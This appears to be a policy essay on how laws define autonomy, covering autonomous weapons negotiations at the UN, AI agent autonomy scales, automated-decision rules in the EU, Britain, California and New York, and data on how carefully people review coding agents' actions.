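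The ability to intervene may be of little use if the operator has no independent way to judge the target. In March 2003, a US Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. A US Defense Science Board task force later found that the battery's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

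A weapon's description doesn't always make clear which class it belongs to. Jurist's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) argues that the American definition now covers weapons in the field, citing Bullfrog, a system that the US Marine Corps selected in July. Bullfrog tracks drones and automatically aims a gun at them. But if a marine has to choose each drone before the gun fires, Bullfrog is semi-autonomous. The American definition also covered weapons in service before Bullfrog, since it has included the Phalanx from the start.

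These rules may soon change. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua article based on a Washington Post report, says that President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026. The order allowed 90 days, but the government had not published a new version by late September. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued in July for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them.

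### The UN expert group's working definition, 2024 to 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as booby traps and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to agree on elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it during the talks. Its main verbs changed often, according to Sari's history of the wording.

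| Version | What the system does without human intervention | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | "identify, select and engage" a target, or support these tasks | First provisional agreement |
| November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage" | Drops systems that only support these tasks |
| May 2025 | "select and engage" | Treats identification as part of selection |
| December 2025 | "identify, select, and engage" | Covers a system even if an operator sets the parameters of its targets |
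| June 2026 | The same three tasks | Excludes a system if the people behind the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets" |
| September 2026 | The same three tasks | Adds loss of life to the main sentence |

The August 2024 wording might have covered software that recommends targets to an officer, which armies increasingly use. Later versions dropped the word "support", so this software falls outside the definition if the officer makes the choice and another weapon carries out the attack.

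The dispute over "and/or" was about how many weapons to cover. Some delegations wanted "and" because they feared regulating weapons that armies already use lawfully. Others wanted "and/or" because, under "and", a state could keep a weapon outside the definition by leaving one of the tasks to a person. For example, a drone might find a vehicle, classify it as a tank and ask an operator to approve the attack. Even if the operator approved every request within two seconds, the state could claim that a human selected the target.

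Sari takes this concern seriously but thinks "and/or" is the wrong remedy. People and machines share both identification and selection, since a person usually decides what kind of thing to look for and the machine finds a particular example. Sari would therefore return to "select and engage", with "select" covering everything from search to approval, and ask which parts of that work people do. This describes how the weapons work more accurately, but a regulator would still have to decide whether an operator who approved a target in two seconds had made a real choice.

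The group also disagreed about the meaning of "identify". *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* (Varella, 2025), written for the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, explains that some delegations took it to mean recognising something that matches a stored description, while others took it to mean writing the description. The ICRC warned that the second reading would exclude many autonomous weapons, because people write their target descriptions. It proposed a definition that limited "identify" to scanning and matching. The chair left that definition out in December 2025, but added that a system still counts if an operator sets the parameters of its targets.

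That sentence brought in systems that work like the Harpy, but some delegations worried that the text also covered ordinary homing missiles. In 2026 the chair added the exclusion for attacks in which people determine the specific target or group. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting on the afternoon of 31 August, Bangladesh objected to this exclusion because "a specific group of targets" could mean a category, such as all the trucks in a valley, from which the machine picks. It preferred "a group of specific targets", meaning trucks that a person has already chosen one by one.

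Ireland, supporting Brazil and Pakistan, objected to the same sentence for a different reason, which was that an operator's assessment gets less reliable the longer and farther a weapon flies. Suppose an operator identifies three military trucks in a car park at noon and sends a drone that arrives at six. By then the army may have left and a bakery may have parked its vans there. The exclusion seems to apply because the operator determined a specific group of targets, even though the drone might attack the wrong vehicles. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack, which would address this problem better than moving the word "specific".

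States argued over the word "lethal" for a decade. Varella lists China, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Ukraine and the United States among those that wanted to keep it because it was in the group's mandate. Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and others replied that the law of war doesn't classify weapons by whether they kill, and that autonomous weapons can also injure people and destroy property. The December 2025 text kept the word, but added that a weapon still counts if someone uses it without causing death. In August 2026, South Korea suggested putting lethal force or death into the main sentence as well. Panama opposed limiting the text to weapons that kill, because the law of war also protects civilians from injury.

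The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The agreed description covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The test is capability, so a weapon that can kill should still count when someone uses it to destroy an empty building, while a weapon that can only damage equipment probably would not.

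The phrase "operating together" replaced "functionally integrated", which some delegations had disliked. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) warns that this may widen the definition. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not functionally integrated with it, because the battery can fire without the station, but the two might still be "operating together". In a network where any of ten sensors might supply the target to any of five weapons, it may be impossible to say in advance which parts make up the autonomous weapon. A state might then have to legally review equipment that isn't a weapon. The same difficulty arises with an orchestrator and its sub-agents, although in the weapons case the risk is that the definition covers too much.

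While delegations argued over the definition, the rules attached to it got weaker. According to Xinhua's account of the Washington Post investigation, the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting on the last day, with the UN's cameras off. The two countries pushed through the removal of requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably and that users consider ethics. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) adds that a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI was also removed. A state has less reason to fight a broad definition if it expects the duties to be light, which may help explain why the group reached agreement.

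### The November 2026 Review Conference

The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' work. By early September, more than 70 states had backed the rolling text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A bloc of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a legally binding protocol. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

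The UN arms conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument". Members will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

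Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft changed overnight. At about 2 a.m. it still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold, who supports a treaty, says the resulting process gives either Russia or the United States a veto over binding rules in the convention. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

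The September definition therefore doesn't bind anyone yet. It will probably be the starting point for the next two years of drafting, and states can reopen the parts they disliked.

### Do states choose definitions to protect their own weapons?

Varella points out that the countries defending the word "lethal" are among the most heavily armed states and their allies, and suggests that some may want an agreement that covers very few weapons. China's 2018 list supports this suspicion more strongly than the dispute over "lethal" does. That year China announced its support for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but under its own definition the ban would not have affected any weapon in the table. Britain's definition also let it say that it had no autonomous weapons while its ships carried the Phalanx.

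The American definition fits this account less well, because it covers several of America's own weapons. But the directive requires only an internal review for weapons that meet the definition, and it exempts the defensive weapons the United States already had from that review. A state can accept a broad definition when the duties are light and it controls the exemptions. China attached its definition to a ban, which gave it a reason to keep the definition narrow. None of this proves what any government intended, since a government might sincerely believe that only a machine with something like human judgment should be called autonomous.

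Governments that want a high threshold also have a good military argument. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last 1.5 kilometres to a ship, roughly the Phalanx's effective range, in five seconds. If several missiles arrive at once, no sailor can choose and approve a target for each shot. A treaty that banned every weapon meeting the American definition would leave the crew with a gun they couldn't use in time. It would also ban a weapon that mostly shoots at missiles, in places with few civilians.

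That is an argument against a broad ban, but not necessarily against a broad definition. France told the expert group that the definition should stay broad, and several delegations stressed that a weapon can fall within the definition without being illegal. The ICRC has taken this approach since 2021. It recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that attack people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and restricting the others by target, place and duration. Under these rules the Phalanx would count as an autonomous weapon, but a navy could keep using it.

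Armed states may not find this reassuring, because a covered weapon would still need testing, legal reviews and operator training, and a later conference could add a prohibition to the existing definition. Their fear of a later prohibition is reasonable, since rules are easier to change once everyone has agreed which weapons they apply to. But a definition that excludes the Phalanx by requiring human-like understanding also excludes the Harpy, which can search a large area for hours. An exception for defending crewed ships against missiles, like the American one, would protect the useful Phalanx gun without exempting the Harpy.

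### Regulating human control without an agreed definition

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and the ICRC now uses it too. The aim is to specify what people must know, decide and be able to do before a weapon applies force, whatever the weapon is called. ESIL's *Filling the Empty Box* explores how a new protocol to the convention could make such control a legal requirement. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of its directive. The rolling text combined the two approaches in "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

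None of these phrases is precise enough to apply without more detail. The December version of the expert group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) supplies some. Under it, states should limit the types of targets a weapon can attack by itself, and the duration, area and number of those attacks. They should make sure that the weapon can't significantly change its own mission, for example through learning, without human intervention. Someone should also be able to deactivate it in good time, or it should be able to destroy or disable itself.

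These limits separate the four weapons better than any of the definitions do. The Phalanx fires at missiles and aircraft close to its own ship, and the crew can turn it off. The Harpy attacks only radars, but its users would have to restrict its search area and flight time to comply. A mine with no self-destruct mechanism meets almost none of the limits, because it can remain in place for decades and kill anyone who steps on it. The limits are matters of degree, so a state can't escape them just by having an operator press a button. The main weakness of the December text is that it says states "should" apply these limits, while its prohibitions mostly cover weapons that nobody could use lawfully anyway.

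An agreement on human control still needs to specify which weapons it covers. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) notes that states have no shared understanding of the term "autonomous weapons", and instead describes a process in which people decide on an attack without fixing its exact times and places. Sensors then collect data, software compares the data with stored target profiles, and the weapon applies force before any person has evaluated the data. This description is in effect a definition, and it's useful because it avoids the words "autonomous", "select" and "lethal".

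Another option, which Russia prefers, is to rely on duties that already apply to every weapon. The law of war requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. The ICRC suggests that they must finish verifying this before they launch an autonomous weapon. Sari disagrees, because the duty concerns the particular object under attack. An operator can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object the weapon finds an hour later will be a launcher or a lorry. On Sari's reading, part of the checking has to happen after launch, and the weapon may have to do it. Existing law does apply to autonomous weapons, as Russia argues, but lawyers who accept the same rule can disagree about whether a person must check the final target.

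## Defining AI agents by how much they do alone

An autonomy-threshold definition covers an AI agent once it does enough without a person. A law can set that threshold as a level on a scale or with a single word, such as "solely" in European data protection law. Either way, someone has to decide how much a person must do before a decision counts as theirs, the question that divided the arms negotiators in Geneva.

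### Scales of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user. They describe one agent at five levels. It has the same model and tools at each level, and the user always asks it to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user runs the project |
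| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the tasks; the user can take over any of them |
| 3 | Consultant | Does the research, but asks for preferences and direction along the way |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or plans something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything; the user can read the logs and press an off switch |

The model and tools never change, so autonomy here is a design choice separate from capability. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the request, "human or AI". If an AI orchestrator must approve every step its payment sub-agent takes, the sub-agent has low autonomy on this scale, even though no human sees the payment. A legislature that borrowed the scale would therefore have to specify that the user is human.

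Feng and colleagues also suggest that a public body, nonprofit or company could certify the highest level at which an agent operates. The certifier would give the agent a set of tasks to do without help, then gradually add help until the agent reached a chosen success rate. An agent that reached it alone would be level 5. Oddly, this means a less competent agent can get a lower level. An agent that completes 85% of the tasks alone is level 5 if the pass mark is 80%. If the pass mark is 90%, it needs help and drops to level 4 or below, though its design and permissions are the same.

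Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat autonomy as only one of four dimensions, alongside efficacy (how much a system can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), goal complexity and generality. They adapted their autonomy scale, which runs from A.0 to A.5, from the levels for self-driving cars. They score four systems.

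| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

A law with a threshold at A.3 would treat a program that can only affect a board game the same as one that can operate a computer. Raising the threshold to A.4 would exclude both and leave only the car. Efficacy separates the two programs better, but its scale doesn't fit software agents well. It classifies environments as simulated, physical or "mediated" (the system affects the outside world only through people). An agent that deletes a live database touches no physical object and needs no person to act for it, so it doesn't clearly belong in any of the three categories.

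China's 2026 policy on agents sorts decisions, instead of whole systems, into three tiers: those only the user can make, those the agent can make with permission, and those the agent can make alone. It also gives users the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and, in Geopolitechs' translation, "ultimate decision-making authority" over them. Sorting by decision suits a general agent, which might draft a letter freely but need permission to send money. However, the policy doesn't list which decisions belong in which tier, and it's unclear how a user can have ultimate authority over a payment that has already gone through. The tiers also don't determine which agents need filing or testing, so a company can't escape those duties by making its medical agent ask for permission.

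A law that only named a level would be ambiguous, because researchers number and name the levels differently. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts Feng's five levels and traces such scales back to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) numbers its levels from 0 to 4, so its highest level has the number 4, the same as Feng's approver level. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, lists a scale on which the "consultant" is the AI at level 2, whereas Feng and colleagues use that name for the human at level 3.

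### Tesla's Level 2

The levels for cars come from SAE J3016, an engineering standard, and some laws already depend on them. At Level 2 the software steers and brakes, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At Level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over. California treats a vehicle as autonomous only if it is Level 3 or higher. A company that tests such a vehicle on public roads needs a permit and must report crashes and each time the software hands over control or a test driver takes it.

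In late 2020 Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that the Full Self-Driving software it was trying out with customers was Level 2, and that the finished version of its city-driving feature would be too. Tesla argued that the software doesn't make the car autonomous, because the driver remains responsible and must watch the road at all times. On that reading, the state's testing rules did not apply.

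William Widen and Philip Koopman, a law professor and an engineer, argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation and Trust* (2022) that Tesla was really testing a Level 4 design, one that can drive without any human ready to take over. The standard that defines these levels makes a feature's level depend on the manufacturer's design intent, which favours Tesla, but it also warns against classing a Level 4 design as Level 2 just because a test driver is supervising it. Tesla's statements about its intent also conflicted, since its lawyers described a feature that would always need a driver while its chief executive, Elon Musk, was promising customers cars that could drive without one.

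The department said in early 2022 that it was reconsidering Tesla's classification. In December 2025, in a separate case about advertising, it adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had been misleading. Tesla objected that no customer had come forward to complain.

An AI agent's vendor could copy Tesla's argument by writing in its terms that the user must supervise every action. That would help settle who is to blame for an accident, but it wouldn't show that the user was actually supervising the agent.

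### When one setting changes the level

An agent's autonomy depends on how it is deployed, and a user or vendor can change it in a menu, whereas a car's automation level tends to stay the same from one trip to the next. A law that uses autonomy as a threshold may therefore classify the same product in two ways on the same day.

Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from August 14, an automated check would review each action in new sessions on several plans, and the agent would normally carry on without asking anyone. Hall (2026) reported the switch in *PSA* that day. Under a clause covering software that takes two or more actions in a row without approval, the switch would have made Claude Code a covered agent by default. Customers who had fixed their own default to manual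 approval would have stayed outside the clause, even though they used the same software.

Many users had already changed the setting themselves. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands through without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Claude Code was designed to ask first, but describing it that way would have been wrong about much of its use.

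This is a good reason not to base a provider's duties on autonomy in use, because the provider can't control it after the sale. The objection is weaker for deployers, because whoever turns approvals off knows it, and a law could reasonably expect more of them from then on. A law could also cover any product that has a mode in which it acts alone, just as Directive 3000.09 doesn't class weapons with such a mode as semi-autonomous. Osmond and Jego's argument that autonomy lies in the software's loop supports this approach, since changing a setting doesn't remove the loop. But the law would then cover nearly every coding agent on sale, and the test would no longer separate supervised agents from unsupervised ones.

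### "Solely" automated decisions in Europe

Data protection law has used an autonomy test since long before companies sold AI agents. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

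Companies could try to avoid Article 22 by adding a human reviewer, so that decisions are no longer "solely" automated. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they endorsed in 2018. Under the guidelines, a company can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A clerk who clicks "accept" under several hundred rankings a day may well have the authority, but it's less clear that the clerk has time to review them, and the guidelines don't set a minimum review time.

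In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, SCHUFA gave her only a general outline and argued that it had merely supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. The court reasoned that accepting this argument would leave a gap in the law. SCHUFA wouldn't owe her an explanation because it hadn't made a decision, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how the score worked.

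The ruling matters for agents because its test depends on how much a person relies on the software's output, not only on whether a person was involved. If a recruiter nearly always interviews the people an agent ranks highest, the ranking could count as the decision, and the company that produces it as the decision-maker. It is uncertain what "strongly" means. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the applicant had a poor score. A lender that refuses 95% of people with poor scores would therefore probably meet the test, but one that refuses 60% might not, and an applicant is unlikely to know the lender's percentage.

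Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The new wording makes a token reviewer a much weaker defence. But companies also have less reason to evade the definition, because the same act lets them make most of these decisions by machine as long as they tell the people affected and let them object and reach a human. The strict limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

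### California's "solely", "primarily" and "corroborate"

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947 on September 30, 2026. From July 2027, an employer in the state may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must have a human "corroborate" the decision and must notify the employee in writing. If it relies on the output less than that, neither duty applies. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) note in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other US state bans sole reliance, and that Newsom vetoed a different version in 2025.

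The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), defines none of the three words. An employer can avoid "solely" by involving one manager. The human may "corroborate" using the same data the system used, although the word sounds more demanding. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a packer because her scanner recorded 40 items an hour instead of 90. A manager opens the scanner's log, sees 40 and confirms the decision. If the scanner was faulty, this check would not catch the error.

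California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis from June, describes a stronger version that the legislature considered, which required a human reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information. It also gives an example of why this might matter. Bad data led one employer's system to dismiss a California software developer and lock him out of his office and computer, and he lost three weeks' pay before the employer corrected the mistake. The final text doesn't require an independent investigation, though a reviewer may still consult personnel files or interview witnesses. The June version also let workers sue, whereas the final act leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

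The act makes a nominal reviewer less useful by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer with no records can't win just by claiming that a manager decided. But the clause refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the act refers to discipline and termination. "Deactivation" usually means closing a gig worker's account, and seems to be left over from the June version, which covered independent contractors. An employer that used software to choose whom to lay off, without alleging misconduct, could therefore argue that the state still has the burden of proof.

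WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce complained of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards". The Chamber was right about the standards, though undefined words may help employers as often as they hurt them. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advises employers to have a trained person review each recommendation before acting on it and to document the review. A careless employer can fill in the same form as one who investigated, after only a minute with the scanner log, but risks a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

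### New York City's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, leaves employers to judge how much they rely on software. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The city's rules limit the phrase to three cases: the employer considers only the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgment. An employer that gives the software's score 45% of the weight and an interview 55% is outside the law, unless it lets the score overrule the interview.

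In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that their recruiters' views carry more weight than the software's output. Neither group has to publish anything, even a statement that the law doesn't apply to them, so outsiders can't distinguish them from employers that are ignoring their duties. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, and the usual rule of thumb treats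 a figure below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. Employers' discretion may also explain these results, since an employer whose audit has poor results has a reason to decide that its tool was never covered.

The New York State Comptroller's office audited the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The responsible city department had received two complaints in about two years. It checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department evidently missed a lot, although these were only potential violations, and a company's website doesn't show how much weight its recruiters give a score.

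California's SB 947 may create the same problem, because an employee who receives no notice can't tell whether the employer relied mainly on a manager or ignored the law. The shifted burden of proof helps only after the employee or an official discovers that the employer used a system.

### How much agents do alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the best public data on what a threshold would cover. The company needed a definition it could count with, so it defined an agent by its tools rather than its autonomy. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 used it in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

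The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. If a law had covered any agent that works alone for 30 minutes, fewer than one turn in a thousand would have qualified in October, but more than one in a thousand would have by January. An agent could also fall outside the law again if a faster model finished the same work in 20 minutes. These run times are already dated, since Anthropic's November guide *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely.

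Anthropic also examined about a million actions that its customers' software took through tools. It found that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way" and that 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% may include actions that no person saw, because someone who can step in may not be looking. The figure could also be too low, since Anthropic can't see later reviews in a customer's own systems. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could only partly check the results. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%), probably in part because approving each step is impractical when there are many.

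Anthropic had Claude rate the actions for autonomy and risk on scales from 1 to 10. Some groups of actions scored much higher on one scale than on the other.

| What the agent was doing | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that computer systems are running | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Putting fixes into live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
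| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

A legal threshold at an autonomy score of 6 would cover the meeting reminders and leave out the chemicals and the medical records. Anthropic picked these groups because they were extreme, so they exaggerate the mismatch. Some of the actions may also have been simulations. The pattern is partly good news, because it suggests that people watch dangerous work more closely. But it also means a law based on autonomy alone would apply mainly to tasks that people had felt safe leaving to a machine.

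### How carefully people read approval requests

All these tests assume that a person who approves an action has considered it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of permission prompts. It attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But when Claude Code presented a plan, users rejected it 39% of the time, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands.

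Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each worked on a coding task, and at one point the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than someone with a live customer database. Anthropic also had a reason to publish unflattering figures about people, because it was arguing for replacing these prompts with its own automated check. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers worked in the same artificial setting throughout.

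The company then looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions in which a person approved the actions, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. The sample included only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share data, and a model did the grading, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use. Still, they are a reason for a legislature to hesitate before exempting an agent because a person approves its actions.

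### An agent with 120 actions to take

Suppose a law covers any AI system that acts "without human approval", and a company has a coding agent move its customer records to a new database, which takes 120 actions. At first, an employee approves each action before the agent takes it, spending ten seconds on each and 20 minutes in total. The company then changes a setting so that the agent writes a one-page plan, which the employee reads for five minutes and approves. The agent then carries out the same 120 actions without further approval.

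A human approved the work both times, so the company can argue that the law did not cover the agent in either case. Feng's scale would at least reflect the change, because an agent that must ask before every action has low autonomy, while one that consults the user about a plan and then does the work is closer to level 3.

Now suppose that one of the 120 commands would delete the wrong table, and that it is equally likely to come at any point. If the employee performs like Anthropic's testers, she has about a 17% chance of catching it among the first 50 prompts and a 5% chance among the other 70. Her overall chance is

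(50 × 0.17 + 70 × 0.05) ÷ 120 = 0.10

or one in ten. That is probably generous, since her attention would start to fade before the fiftieth prompt. With the plan, she has no chance of catching the bad command in advance because she never sees it. But she may be much more likely to notice a mistake in the plan itself, such as deleting the old records before anyone has checked the new ones.

The stricter clause about two or more unapproved actions in a row would regulate the agent with the approved plan and exempt the one with 120 prompts, even though the employee may have understood the job better when she read the plan. The company could escape the law by turning the prompts back on, and the employee would go back to clicking "approve" every ten seconds.

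## Drafting against evasion and obsolescence

Some companies will turn permission prompts back on if doing so takes them outside a law's scope. Drafters have written clauses that make such moves harder, or that let a definition change with the technology. Each has a drawback, usually less certainty for companies or more work for regulators.

### A broad term with narrower classes

A layered definition starts with a broad term and puts duties only on smaller classes within it. California's SB 53 starts with a "foundation model", which is trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training compute exceeds a set threshold. A "frontier developer" trains a frontier model, and a "large frontier developer" also exceeds a revenue threshold. The legislature can reuse the broad term in another law and apply that law's duties to a different smaller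 class, which limits scope creep.

The drawback is that a reader has to follow four definitions to find out who has which duty. A later bill that copied "foundation model" without the narrower classes within it would also cover far more developers than SB 53 does.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, uses the term "Agentic AI" without defining it. It puts agentic AI under a catch-all code for emerging technologies that no other code covers. The codes only specify which kinds of AI a testing body is qualified to assess, so a dispute over whether a product is agentic would matter little unless a later law gave the code a larger role, such as by requiring a licence for everything under it.

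### Alternative triggers

The same regulation added a ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, which applies from 2 December 2026. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended for this purpose, or by selling one that lacks reasonable safeguards and whose design makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification.

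The second trigger covers a provider whose documents forbid something its product readily does. The AI Act's high-risk rules have no similar trigger, which leaves a gap for an office agent that ranks job applicants despite a disclaimer. If they had one, the provider would have to accept the duties or make the agent refuse to rank applicants. Some refusals would be unnecessary, for example when a user asks which of two nephews has the better CV.

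A law with alternative triggers covers anything that meets any one of them, so each trigger must be narrow enough to stand alone. The June draft of California's SB 1106 would have failed this test because one of its conditions was little more than "executing tasks".

### Rebuttable presumptions

A presumption lets a regulator rely on a fact it can check and leaves the company to prove that it is an exception. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, presumes that a model above the compute threshold for systemic risk has "high impact capabilities". A developer above that threshold gains little by testing its model with a weak scaffold to make it look less capable, because the Commission doesn't have to prove what the model can do.

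An annex to the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, contains a second presumption. When the Commission considers whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, it must presume that the model has a high impact on the EU market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users. Such users are easy to count, but a provider that sells through one reseller might argue that it has only one.

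A presumption is fairest when the party that has to rebut it holds the evidence. A developer can describe how it trained and tested its model, but a haulage firm that downloaded the model would struggle to prove what the model can't do.

### Anti-avoidance clauses and fair notice

Tax law has long used clauses that apply to the substance of a transaction rather than its form. Section 245 of Canada's Income Tax Act lets the tax authority cancel a benefit if three conditions hold: the taxpayer gained a tax benefit, arranged the transaction to get it, and thereby defeated the purpose of the provisions it relied on. Until 2024, the tax benefit had to be the transaction's primary purpose, but since then it has only had to be one of the main purposes.

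Canada's Supreme Court doesn't apply the rule to every tax avoidance scheme. In *Canada Trustco* (2005), a lender bought trailers for C$120 million, leased them back to the seller and claimed depreciation, though it bore very little financial risk. The court sided with the lender because Parliament had based depreciation on cost, which the lender had paid. It added that the taxpayer gets the benefit of the doubt when abuse is unclear.

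The court reached the opposite result in *Deans Knight* (2023). A company had about C$90 million in unused losses and other deductions, and a restriction could deny it their use if someone acquired control of the company and its business changed. An investor avoided buying a majority of the votes but used a contract to obtain much the same power. The court held, seven to one, that this defeated the purpose of the restriction.

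A law on agents could have a similar rule for a company that divided one agent into five programs to escape the words "several steps". Proving the company's purpose would be harder than in tax, because engineers often have good technical reasons for using sub-agents. The law would also need to state its purpose clearly, for instance to prevent unsupervised changes to other people's money and records. Otherwise a court could not tell an abuse from a lawful design.

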